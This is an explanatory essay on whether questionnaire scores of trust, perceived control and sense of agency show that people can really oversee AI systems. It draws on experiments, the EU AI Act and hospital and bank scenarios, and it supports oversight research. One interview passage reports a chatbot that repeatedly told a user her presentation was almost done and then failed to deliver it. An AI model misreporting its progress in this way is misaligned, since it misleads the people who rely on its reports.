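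Trust scores had no significant correlation with the label's effect on people's answers. But with 103 participants, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about .27 or larger. It would probably have missed one as small as the .15 in Patton's review, so the result leaves open whether trust scores reflect bias. A direct test would compare each person's trust score with that person's sensitivity and bias over many decisions.

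Asking radiologists how well they can spot the software's errors is unlikely to be a good substitute for testing them. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI with their scores on a test of it. The average correlation was .055, but all three studies came from one research programme. Knowing about AI is different from being able to catch its mistakes, but people may misjudge how good they are at either. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital has to compare its radiologists' decisions with biopsies or other evidence of what was on the scans.

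## Whether feeling in control matches having control

People can misjudge their influence over a system as easily as they misjudge their skill at catching its errors. Suppose a hospital adds an override button to its scan-reading software, and the radiologists' average score for perceived control rises from 3.2 to 5.0 out of 7. The score may have risen because the radiologists can now change more diagnoses and have noticed this. Or the button may only have made them feel in control, in which case the score would have risen just as much if the button had not been connected to the patient records.

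A valid scale of perceived control could produce a higher score whether or not people actually have more control. The dispute is over whether people's belief that they have control is good evidence that they do. Experiments can help, because researchers can set how much control people have and compare it with what they report. Some researchers don't ask about control at all and instead infer the sense of agency from how people perceive time.

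### How intentional binding works

As the entry *Sense of Agency* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it. Implicit measures such as intentional binding don't require people to think about agency at all. Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, describe the standard method, in which people watch a clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. It needs four measurements:

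1. People press a button, nothing follows, and they report where the hand was when they pressed.
2. People hear a beep without pressing anything, and report where the hand was when they heard it.
3. People press the button, a beep follows after a short delay, and they report the time of the press.
4. They do the same again, but report the time of the beep.

The first two measurements are baselines. When a press causes a beep, people typically report the press as later than in the baselines and the beep as earlier. If the press shifts by 15 milliseconds and the beep by 45, the binding is 60 milliseconds, and a real interval of 250 milliseconds seems to last about 190. Researchers interpret the shortening as a sign that the person felt they had caused the beep.

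A simpler method is to ask people how long the interval lasted. This also needs a baseline, because people misjudge short intervals anyway. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) criticises studies that treat the raw error as binding. If someone estimates a 250-millisecond interval as 200 milliseconds after their own press and 230 after an event they had no part in, the binding is 30 milliseconds, not 50.

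Neither method would be easy to use during a radiologist's working day. Bergström and colleagues needed about 80 minutes per person to compare three input devices using the clock method, which works only for single actions such as a button press.

### Rising automation in a flight task

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied the idea to automation. Thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and engage it. Automation detected the conflict every time, but the other steps varied:

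| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Automation | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Automation | Automation | Participant |
| Full | Automation | Automation | Automation |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between engaging the command and a message reporting whether the conflict was over. At full automation, they estimated the delay between a light and sound and that message instead. After nine manoeuvres at one level of automation, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres, from 0 to 3.

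As automation increased, the estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell. The first three levels all ended with the same keypress, so the difference between them must come from the earlier steps. People seem to have felt less agency when they carried out a decision the automation had made. A doctor who clicks "accept" on a finished diagnosis is in a similar position. However, the estimates did not differ clearly at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds.

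Berberian and colleagues correlated each person's delay estimates and ratings across the four levels of automation. The average correlation was −.84, which they took as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation rests on only four points, and two measures that both change steadily with automation will usually correlate strongly.

The experiment is also weak evidence that ratings track real influence. Participants lost real control at each level and could see that they had lost it, so their ratings could have reflected either the loss itself or their awareness of it. The researchers could have separated the two by letting participants choose a heading and then secretly using the autopilot's instead.

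### Doubts about what binding measures

*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) used virtual reality to test whether binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its outcome, depends on intention or only on causality. People pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move by itself. The interval seemed equally short after their own press and the virtual hand's, although they reported more agency over their own.

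Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. In their first experiment, 26 people estimated the interval at an average of 271 milliseconds after their own press, 335 after the virtual hand's and 308 when the button moved by itself. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that Suzuki and colleagues had hidden the difference by mixing short and long intervals at random, which pulls people's estimates towards the average. But when they mixed the intervals too, their participants still showed more binding for intended presses. This strengthens the case that intention increases binding, but it doesn't explain why the two teams got different results.

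In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared voluntary presses with presses in which the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down. Participants estimated the time between each press and its outcome. Their estimates were equally short for both kinds of press, and shorter than when an event on the screen replaced the press. This suggests that binding, the shortening of these estimates, doesn't depend on intention. If so, a radiologist who clicks through a hundred results without thinking could show strong binding, because her clicks still cause something.

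Binding is even less reliable as a measure of one person's sense of agency. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had average shifts for the press or the beep in the opposite direction to the one binding predicts, although the group averages looked normal. A hospital could not use such scores to identify which of its radiologists had lost their sense of agency.

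Binding and agency ratings also diverge when researchers change the setting. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), people in virtual reality reported more agency when they pressed a button voluntarily than when they did not, whether their avatar moved with them or stayed still. Binding appeared only with the moving avatar, and only at a delay of 200 milliseconds.

Bergström and colleagues think that ratings of control also depend on other parts of the experience. They found more binding when people tapped their own skin than when they used a touchpad or a button. In a simple game, people also rated their control higher with the skin than with the touchpad, but not higher than with the button, which performed better. A responsive override button could therefore score well for control partly because it is pleasant to use.

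### A partner who could step in

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, found that working with an artificial partner moved the two measures in opposite directions, raising implicit sense of agency and lowering explicit sense of agency. In their online task, a circle grew on the screen and participants pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the maximum if the circle turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with an artificial partner called Bobby, which could also stop the circle. The researchers programmed Bobby to act in 30% of rounds, and only once the circle was close to its full size.

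After each round, participants held down a key to reproduce the interval between a tone and the circle's change of colour, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. A ratio below 1 in the table means the interval seemed shorter than it was. The researchers analysed data from 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, excluding rounds in which participants could act but did not.

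| Condition | Control rating, first experiment | Interval ratio, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment | Interval ratio, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 0.98 | 72 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watches but cannot act | Not included | Not included | 70 | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63 | 0.91 | 62 | 0.84 |

People reported less control when Bobby could act, but their estimates showed more binding. There is very strong evidence for the lower ratings but only weak evidence for the increase in binding. Over both experiments, the binding data are only about three times as likely if there is a real difference as if there is none. In the second experiment, binding was also not clearly greater with an active Bobby than with one who only watched.

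Le and colleagues emphasise that ratings fell even though participants could always press the key, but the outcome also depended less on what participants did. Doing nothing guaranteed a red circle when they were alone, but led to one only about 70% of the time with Bobby. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a colleague will read every scan after her may accurately report having less control.

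A better sign of error comes from rounds in which participants only watched the circle stop by itself. They had no control, yet their average rating in the first experiment was 32 out of 100. Answers varied widely, and some people may have rated how well the round went. A score of 32 also doesn't mean that someone has about a third of full control.

Earlier work on computer partners found a different pattern for binding. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall, participants touched a pad to produce a tone, believing that a hidden partner might produce it instead. According to the review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions*, the participant always caused the tone, but the researchers gave false feedback about who had. Participants believed the feedback. With a computer partner, there was no binding even when participants believed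 they had caused the tone themselves. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reports that with a human partner, binding appeared regardless of who participants thought was responsible.

Obhi and Hall found that a computer partner removed intentional binding, while Le and colleagues found that one slightly increased it. The tasks differ too much to say why the results differ. In Obhi and Hall's experiment, people's reports of who caused the tone depended on what the researchers told them, even though their real influence stayed the same.

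### Controls that do little or nothing

Even very slight control over an algorithm can make people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held in all three studies even when the researchers severely limited the adjustments, and the size of the limit made little difference.

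The participants did have some control, so these results don't prove an illusion of control. Dietvorst and colleagues also measured which forecasts people chose, not how much control they felt. But if perceived control responds in the same way, a questionnaire score could show that people have some influence without showing how much.

People who can adjust a model's output may still have little control over the decision. Suppose a credit model scores applicants from 0 to 100, the bank approves everyone at 60 or above, and loan officers can move any score by up to two points. An officer can adjust every applicant's score but can change the decision only for those between 58 and 62, who make up 4% of applicants if scores are spread evenly. Officers would fully agree with the questionnaire item "I can adjust the model's assessment" but should agree much less with "I can change who gets a loan."

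In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used an interview study and an online study to test settings for choosing what appeared first in a social media feed, including settings that did not work. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings did anything. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings worked at random. An overseer with a control that does nothing might also blame themselves, and so accept responsibility without having any power.

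*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect than the original study. Both studies also concern social media, where a bad result does the user little harm. They are a reason to test hospital and bank systems for controls that don't work, but a poor basis for predicting how strongly staff would respond to them.

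Other evidence suggests that people are less easily misled about how much control they have. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it really did make one more likely. This challenges what many psychologists have believed since Ellen Langer's experiments in the 1970s, which is that merely having a choice creates an illusion of control, so that people feel luckier with a lottery ticket they picked themselves.

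The two sets of results may be compatible. Anyone can work out that one lottery ticket is as good as another, whereas users of the feed in Vaccaro's study could not easily check whether a setting worked. Illusory control may therefore depend on how hard a control is to test. Controls in high-stakes systems are often hard to test. A safety lead may go years without using the off switch, and a rejected loan applicant who appeals cannot see whether anyone read the appeal.

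There is less research on illusory control over AI. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) analysed brain recordings from 27 people who played a card game about risk with and without what they believed was AI assistance. The belief was associated with changes in two bands of brain activity, which the researchers propose as a continuous measure of perceived agency. However, people who expect help may also pay attention differently or feel less effort, and either could plausibly change the recordings. The study therefore shows that a belief about AI has measurable effects, but not that the signal tracks perceived agency, let alone real control.

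### What daily users report

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (July 2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots every day. The researchers collected video diaries, interviewed people for about two hours in their homes and offices between April and July 2025, and spoke to 12 of them again later. They defined agency as the ability to take meaningful action that shapes the world. This definition is broader than the sense of having caused a particular event, and closer to perceived control over one's life.

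Participants often said that AI had made them better able to get tasks done, think clearly, manage emotions, deal with other people and, less often, find their way through institutions. These gains seemed to matter more to them than errors. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was almost done, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it, but she kept using it. A medical student who had received an invented figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

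The medical student would have scored low on a trust scale, which wouldn't have recorded his reason for continuing. The interviewees also distinguished kinds of control that a general item would combine. Many felt more capable in their own lives but powerless over what AI would do to jobs or society, so the same person could answer "AI gives me more control" with a 6 or a 2, depending on which kind they had in mind.

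The interviews provide much less evidence about influence over consequential decisions. One woman credited AI with getting an abusive manager fired, but her employer made that decision, and nobody knows what would have happened if she had complained without AI. A parent in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism services and said he could now judge clinicians' expertise. To find out whether he had gained influence, a researcher would need to know whether his son's care changed and compare it with the care of children whose parents had no such help. In four cases per country, the researchers also interviewed a friend or relative, which can reveal exaggeration but not what would have happened without AI.

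Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, that AI may boost people's abilities now while weakening them later, and that their data cannot establish causes. Because the study covered daily users, it would also have missed people who felt that a chatbot was taking over and stopped using it. Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the work.

These people chose when to use a chatbot and what to do with its answer. Someone whose benefits were cut by an algorithm did not choose to use it and may have no way to reject its output. Gains in agency from using AI are therefore no evidence of how much control people have when AI makes decisions about them.

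### A test that separates real from apparent power

To find out what a scale responds to, researchers need to vary real and apparent power independently. *Preserving Sense of Agency*, the household robot study, crossed two factors: whether a robot acted autonomously and whether an outsider programmed or operated it. Compared with a robot that they controlled themselves, 21 people rated their agency 0.87 points lower (out of 5) for an autonomous robot that they had programmed, 2.00 lower for one that a professional operated remotely, and 1.88 lower for a fully autonomous one. Who was in charge of the robot mattered more than whether it was autonomous, which a single comparison could not have shown. But people only read about the robots, so their real power never varied.

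A bank could run the experiment with loan officers and invented applicants. The officers would see a credit model's decisions and register any disagreement. The researchers would assign each officer at random to one of four versions:

| Real power | Apparent power | What happens when the officer disagrees | Score if it follows real power | Score if it follows apparent power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
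| Yes | Yes | The officer presses "Override", a message confirms the change, and the decision changes | High | High |
| Yes | No | The screen describes the officer's answer as a comment for the file, but the decision changes | High | Low |
| No | Yes | The officer presses "Override" and a message confirms the change, but the model's decision stands | Low | High |
| No | No | The screen describes the officer's answer as a comment for the file, and the model's decision stands | Low | Low |

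The second and third rows are the informative ones because real and apparent control differ in them. Berberian and colleagues' experiment included neither case, since real and apparent control decreased together. Obhi and Hall varied only who seemed to have caused the tone.

Officers must also be able to find out whether their overrides took effect. Otherwise, the experiment could not show whether their scores follow their actual control. After every ten cases, the bank could show them a list of final decisions, so that an attentive officer would notice if overrides had been ignored. The list should not reveal who repaid. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (2023) reports that a system's reliability affects operators' sense of control, so officers who saw good results might feel more in control for that reason alone.

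Suppose the average scores for perceived control, in the order of the table, are 5.6, 3.4, 5.2 and 3.0 out of 7. The effect of real power is the average of the first two minus the average of the last two, or 4.5 − 4.1 = 0.4. The effect of apparent power is the average of the first and third minus the average of the second and fourth, or 5.4 − 3.2 = 2.2. With 100 officers per version and a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval around each effect is about ±0.24 points. Real power would have a detectable effect, but the score would mostly reflect what the screen showed.

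Given that result, the bank should not treat a high score as evidence that its officers can change decisions. If the two effects were the other way round, the score would be a reasonable first check, at least for officers who can see what happens to their overrides. The researchers should repeat the questionnaire after several more lists of final decisions. If scores in the third version fell as officers learned that their overrides did nothing, the scale would be a better guide to control among experienced staff than among new staff.

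## Whether these scores can inform human oversight

In the EU, companies will soon have to make sure that people can oversee high-risk AI systems, and feeling in control will not be enough. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers systems for purposes such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

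- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much (the Act calls this automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit assessment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, Article 14 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2028. This later date probably applies to a hospital's scan-reading software.

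The duty to stay aware of over-reliance is the closest to what questionnaires measure, because awareness is a state of mind. But trust scales contain no questions about this awareness. A radiologist who scores 6 out of 7 for trust may know that she follows the software too readily, while a colleague who scores 3 may follow it just as often without noticing. Even a question about awareness would leave doubts, since someone can agree that people rely too much on AI without believing that they do so themselves.

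*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard than awareness. It defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. It describes three levels of ambition, in which people take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone.

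They also distinguish layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects the software's output for one patient is overseeing it in real time, so she is both an operator and an overseer. A safety lead who looks for a decline over several months is doing systemic oversight, and a compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual obligations.

Measuring harm directly is difficult because serious harm is rare. Suppose software errors would seriously harm two patients a year without oversight and one a year with it. Ten years of each would produce about 20 and 10 harmed patients, and a standard test would give a p-value of about .07. Even 20 years of data would not clearly show that oversight had halved the harm. Hospitals therefore need earlier evidence, and questionnaire scores are one candidate.

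### What the scores could add

Questionnaires are most useful for explaining behaviour that logs record but don't explain. If radiologists override 1% of the software's results, the software may be excellent, the radiologists may not be checking the results, or their managers may disapprove of overrides.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority, describes a Polish case in which managers disapproved of changes to an algorithm's results in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used the algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from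 above. An inspector who checked the software would have found a working override, but an anonymous question such as "My manager would object if I changed a result" could have exposed the pressure not to use it.

Scores might also give early warning of complacency or disuse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because people can then reasonably turn their attention to other tasks. A long period without visible consequences can make them careless. If the radiologists' average trust rises for a year while the software stays the same, the hospital has reason to find out whether they still check its results. If their trust falls sharply, the hospital has reason to find out whether they have begun to ignore the software.

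The hospital should not depend on this warning, however, because trust ratings stayed flat in the experiment with gradually changing automation.

A questionnaire can show whether people who have a right to contest a decision are able to use it in practice. The EDPS notes that people may not know an automated system was involved. A bank could ask rejected applicants whether they knew they could appeal and whether they felt able to. A low score would be worth acting on whether the appeal process is bad or applicants just don't know about it, because in both cases some of them will not get a mistake corrected. A high score is less informative, because applicants can't see whether anyone reads their appeals.

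The same reasoning applies to overseers. A safety lead who believes the off switch doesn't work is unlikely to use it in an emergency, even if it works. A low score for perceived control therefore always indicates a problem, whereas a high one may reflect real control or an illusion of it.

A company could use questionnaire scores to help it choose between interfaces before deployment. Suppose radiologists test two designs on old scans with known diagnoses. They catch 75% of the software's errors with the first design and 60% with the second, and wrongly override correct results equally often with both. The first design is better even if their average trust in the software is 5.1 with the first and 5.6 with the second. The questionnaire still helps if it shows that radiologists find the first design so annoying that they might avoid it in practice, because a short test would not reveal that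 avoidance.

### What public surveys can tell regulators

Surveys of the public instead measure how much human involvement people want. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two representative surveys of adults in Switzerland, the first of 1,514 people in early 2022 and the second of another 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Participants chose the best way to make each of seven decisions, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness and releasing a prisoner. The table shows the average share of participants who chose each option across the seven decisions. The remaining participants didn't know.

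| Preferred way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The share of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI decisions also rose, from 23.9% to 30.1%. Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together, but support fell for having AI decide and a human check. A quarter wanted no AI involvement, and better human oversight of automated decisions would not satisfy them.

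These figures can help regulators see where the public wants human involvement, and the large samples make them fairly precise. They don't measure trust, which Baumann and colleagues distinguish from acceptance, and each comes from a single question instead of a validated scale. The survey also can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, since much else happened in those 17 months.

Part of the change may come from how people understood the word "AI". The researchers gave everyone the same definition, with examples such as self-driving cars and voice assistants, but people in 2023 may still have pictured a chatbot. The question would then have had a slightly different meaning in each year, which is a problem of measurement invariance. The second survey is also more than three years old, so a regulator should repeat the questions before relying on the percentages.

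These scores don't show whether human oversight works. People may want a human to check every loan decision even if the reviewer approves whatever the model suggests.

### Why a higher score may mean little

The main objection to using these scores is that they can rise while oversight stays the same or gets worse. Flattery can raise trust, and a button that does nothing may raise perceived control. Explanations may have a similar effect. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients using recommendations from an AI system. When the system gave a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. If such explanations also make clinicians feel that they understand the system, their questionnaire scores could rise as their decisions get worse.

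Useful safeguards can also lower ratings. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people had to spend time thinking about a case before making a final decision. They liked the system less, but its output also seemed to influence them less. Evidence for such safeguards is mixed, since Spillner and colleagues found no sign that deciding first reduces overreliance. But a hospital that chose an interface by ratings alone might never find out whether a less popular one was safer.

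Organisations also benefit from high scores. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, warn that without concrete standards, a company could present almost any form of oversight as compliant. An average of 5.8 out of 7 for perceived control would look good in an audit. A company can probably raise the score more cheaply by rewording a confirmation message than by giving staff more time to check results.

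The scores could harm the people who answer the questionnaire. Gaube and colleagues note that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. If a safety lead has agreed with "I could stop the software in time to prevent harm", her employer could cite that answer to blame her after an accident.

Employees may also give the answers that they think their employer wants. There is no direct evidence of this for trust and control scales, but employers clearly influence how staff oversee automated systems. The EDPS gives two examples:

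- Robodebt, an Australian programme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff passed them on without proper review.
- A study for the European Commission included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some of them received recommendations from a fair AI system and others from a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

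People who adapt a loan decision to suit their employer could easily adapt their questionnaire answers too, since they lose nothing by answering favourably.

Supporters of questionnaires can reply that behavioural measures are easy to manipulate too. If a hospital rewards radiologists for overriding the software, they can override correct results. If the hospital tests them only on obvious errors, they will all pass. Collecting answers anonymously, through someone outside the department, would also reduce the pressure to please, though only slightly in a team of four.

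This pressure also mostly pushes scores up, because managers want staff to report that they trust the software and can control it. Low scores are therefore more credible than high ones, and the hospital can take them seriously without accepting high scores as proof. It should not set a target for the score, because that would strengthen the incentive to raise it by any means.

### The right evidence for each condition

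Whether a questionnaire is the right tool depends on which part of oversight is in doubt. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective. Causal power is the ability to change the system's behavior or its consequences. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, above all a wish to reduce risk.

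| Condition | Best evidence | What a questionnaire can add |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Inspection: press the stop button, and follow an override through to the final record | Whether overseers know about the controls, and whether managers discourage their use |
| Epistemic access | Performance test on cases where the system is wrong | Whether information arrives in time and makes sense to overseers |
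| Self-control | Performance test under normal working conditions, and inspection of workloads and shifts | Fatigue, boredom and time pressure |
| Fitting intentions | Inspection of targets and conflicting duties, and decisions in which reducing risk has a cost | Motivation, and pressure from managers |

To check causal power, an inspector needs to try the controls in the running system. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or sending objections to an organisation that ignores them by default. Even a working override button may be useless if there is too little time to use it, for example if the hospital's software sends a result to the patient's doctor ten seconds after the radiologist sees it.

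Epistemic access should be measured with a performance test, because people can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict its mistakes. The EDPS describes a suitable test from a 2023 study in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. Some suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly in those cases, whatever their level of experience. The researchers could detect over-reliance from this drop in accuracy, without asking the radiologists about trust.

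Self-control is harder to test because it can fade during a shift. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight becomes ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while, according to investigators, its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. A ten-minute test at the start of a shift would not show how attention holds up after several hours of uneventful work. A questionnaire can help by asking staff about boredom and exhaustion. General sense-of-agency scales are a poor substitute, because a radiologist may feel that every click was her own even when she had stopped paying attention.

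Questionnaires are perhaps least reliable for assessing fitting intentions, even though this is the condition they seem to suit best. Almost nobody will deny wanting to prevent harm, so the hospital can learn more from the incentives it has created. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI system's rankings. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness means inviting people who seem less suitable. They also suggest that requiring a report after each override could discourage overrides. A hospital could check this by counting the steps needed to accept a result and to reject one.

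Questions about working conditions are probably more useful than questions about attitudes, because staff know their own working day better than the software's reliability. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to understand clearly what they were responsible for, see how the AI made decisions, contribute meaningfully to the process and have contact with other overseers. A hospital could turn these findings into items such as "I know which kinds of error I am responsible for catching" and "I have enough time to check the results I doubt".

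Responsibility can be unclear even when everyone has a formal role. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave problems to the other. A hospital could check for the same risk by asking staff whether they agree with the item "Someone else will notice if I miss an error."

Since all four conditions are necessary, an average across them would be misleading. Suppose an auditor rates each condition from 1 to 7 and gives a safety lead 7 for knowledge, self-control and intentions, but 1 for causal power because the off switch doesn't work. The average is 5.5, although the safety lead can't stop the system. An audit should report the conditions separately and treat the lowest score as the limit on what oversight can achieve.

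### Individual scores and group averages

A hospital might be tempted to set a cut-off and send any radiologist above it for retraining. The standard error of measurement shows why this would be a mistake. If scores on a trust scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of .90, it is

1.2 × √(1 − .90) ≈ 0.38

A radiologist who scores 5 therefore has a 95% band of 5 ± 1.96 × 0.38, or about 4.3 to 5.7. If the cut-off is 5.5, a radiologist whose true score is 5.2 would score above it 21% of the time, and one whose true score is 5.8 would score below it just as often. The hospital would therefore retrain some radiologists who don't need it and miss some who do.

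Changes over time are even less certain, because both measurements contain error. The standard error of a difference between two scores is √2 × 0.38, or about 0.54. A radiologist's score would have to change by more than a point before the hospital could be reasonably confident that the change reflected more than measurement error.

These calculations understate the measurement error if the .90 is Cronbach's alpha, which doesn't account for day-to-day changes in mood or workload. With a retest reliability of .75, the standard error would be 0.6, and the band around a score of 5 would run from 3.8 to 6.2.

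Averages are much more precise. If all 40 radiologists in a department answer, the measurement error in their average is 0.38 / √40, or 0.06, which gives a band of ±0.12. That band applies only to these 40 people. To generalise to other radiologists, the software's maker would have to treat the 40 as a sample, and the standard error would be 1.2 / √40, or 0.19, for a band of about ±0.37. In either case, the average can reveal changes too small to detect in one person's scores.

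Precision doesn't make a cut-off meaningful, though, because radiologists with the same trust score can differ widely in how many errors they catch.

Short performance tests are similarly imprecise when hospitals use them to judge individuals. If a radiologist catches 15 of 20 errors, her observed rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. The hospital should use questionnaires and short tests mainly to assess the department and the system, and should give individuals much longer tests before drawing conclusions about them.

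### What European standards require

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a trust or control scale. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing more detailed requirements, and Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to range from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist might include the statement "The human oversight person has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs", which an auditor could tick after seeing a training certificate. In an experiment, researchers would record which errors overseers caught while monitoring the system. Checklists are cheap but don't show that oversight works. Experiments can, but they are expensive and need expert staff, and their results may not apply to other workplaces.

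The draft European standard on human oversight seems to include elements of both. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's version, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Other clauses cover overriding an output, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. No heading mentions a questionnaire or a trust scale, although the clause on testing could allow one. The draft is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and public consultation runs until 7 October, so the requirements may still change.

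In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends countering automation bias with training and a "forced error mode" in the AI system, which tests users' judgement and how readily they trust its output. The forced error mode tests behaviour, so it fits the Act's definition of automation bias as a tendency to rely on output. A low trust score would not prove to an auditor that staff don't rely on the software too much, because it measures their attitude rather than their behaviour.

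### A defensible way to use the scores

A hospital that wants to use a questionnaire could start with the 40 radiologists who work with its scan-reading software. They would answer the three S-TIAS items and "I am wary of the system", which the hospital would report separately. Four more items would cover control and working conditions, again with separate results:

- "I could correct the record if the software were wrong."
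- "I could override the software without getting into trouble."
- "I have enough time to check the results I doubt."
- "I know which kinds of error I am responsible for catching."

The last four items are new and have not been validated as a scale, so the hospital should first ask a few radiologists how they interpret each one. The whole questionnaire would take about two minutes. Someone outside the department should collect anonymous answers and report only averages. Radiologists would answer after a month with the software, once their first impressions had settled, then every three months and after any major update.

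In the same week, each radiologist would read 25 old scans with confirmed diagnoses. The software's result would be wrong for five and right for 20. Because the scans are old, a missed error harms nobody, and including correct results shows whether radiologists override the software too often. Across the department, this gives 200 wrong results and 800 correct ones. If radiologists catch 75% of the errors in one quarter and 60% in the next, the difference is about three times its standard error, as long as the two sets of scans are equally difficult and the decisions are roughly independent.

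People usually pay more attention when they know they are taking a test, so the radiologists' everyday performance may be worse than their test results. The hospital should therefore also compare their signed reports with later biopsies.

The hospital should decide in advance what it will do about each combination of results:

| Trust score | Test result | Possible explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
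| Rises | Radiologists catch fewer errors | Complacency | Show them the errors they missed, and check how long they spend on each scan |
| Falls | They override more correct results | Disuse | Check whether the software has got worse; if it hasn't, show them its record |
| Stays the same | They catch fewer errors | Heavier workload or a new kind of error | Review staffing and recent updates |
| Rises | They catch as many errors as before, or more | Trust that experience has justified | Leave trust alone and keep testing |

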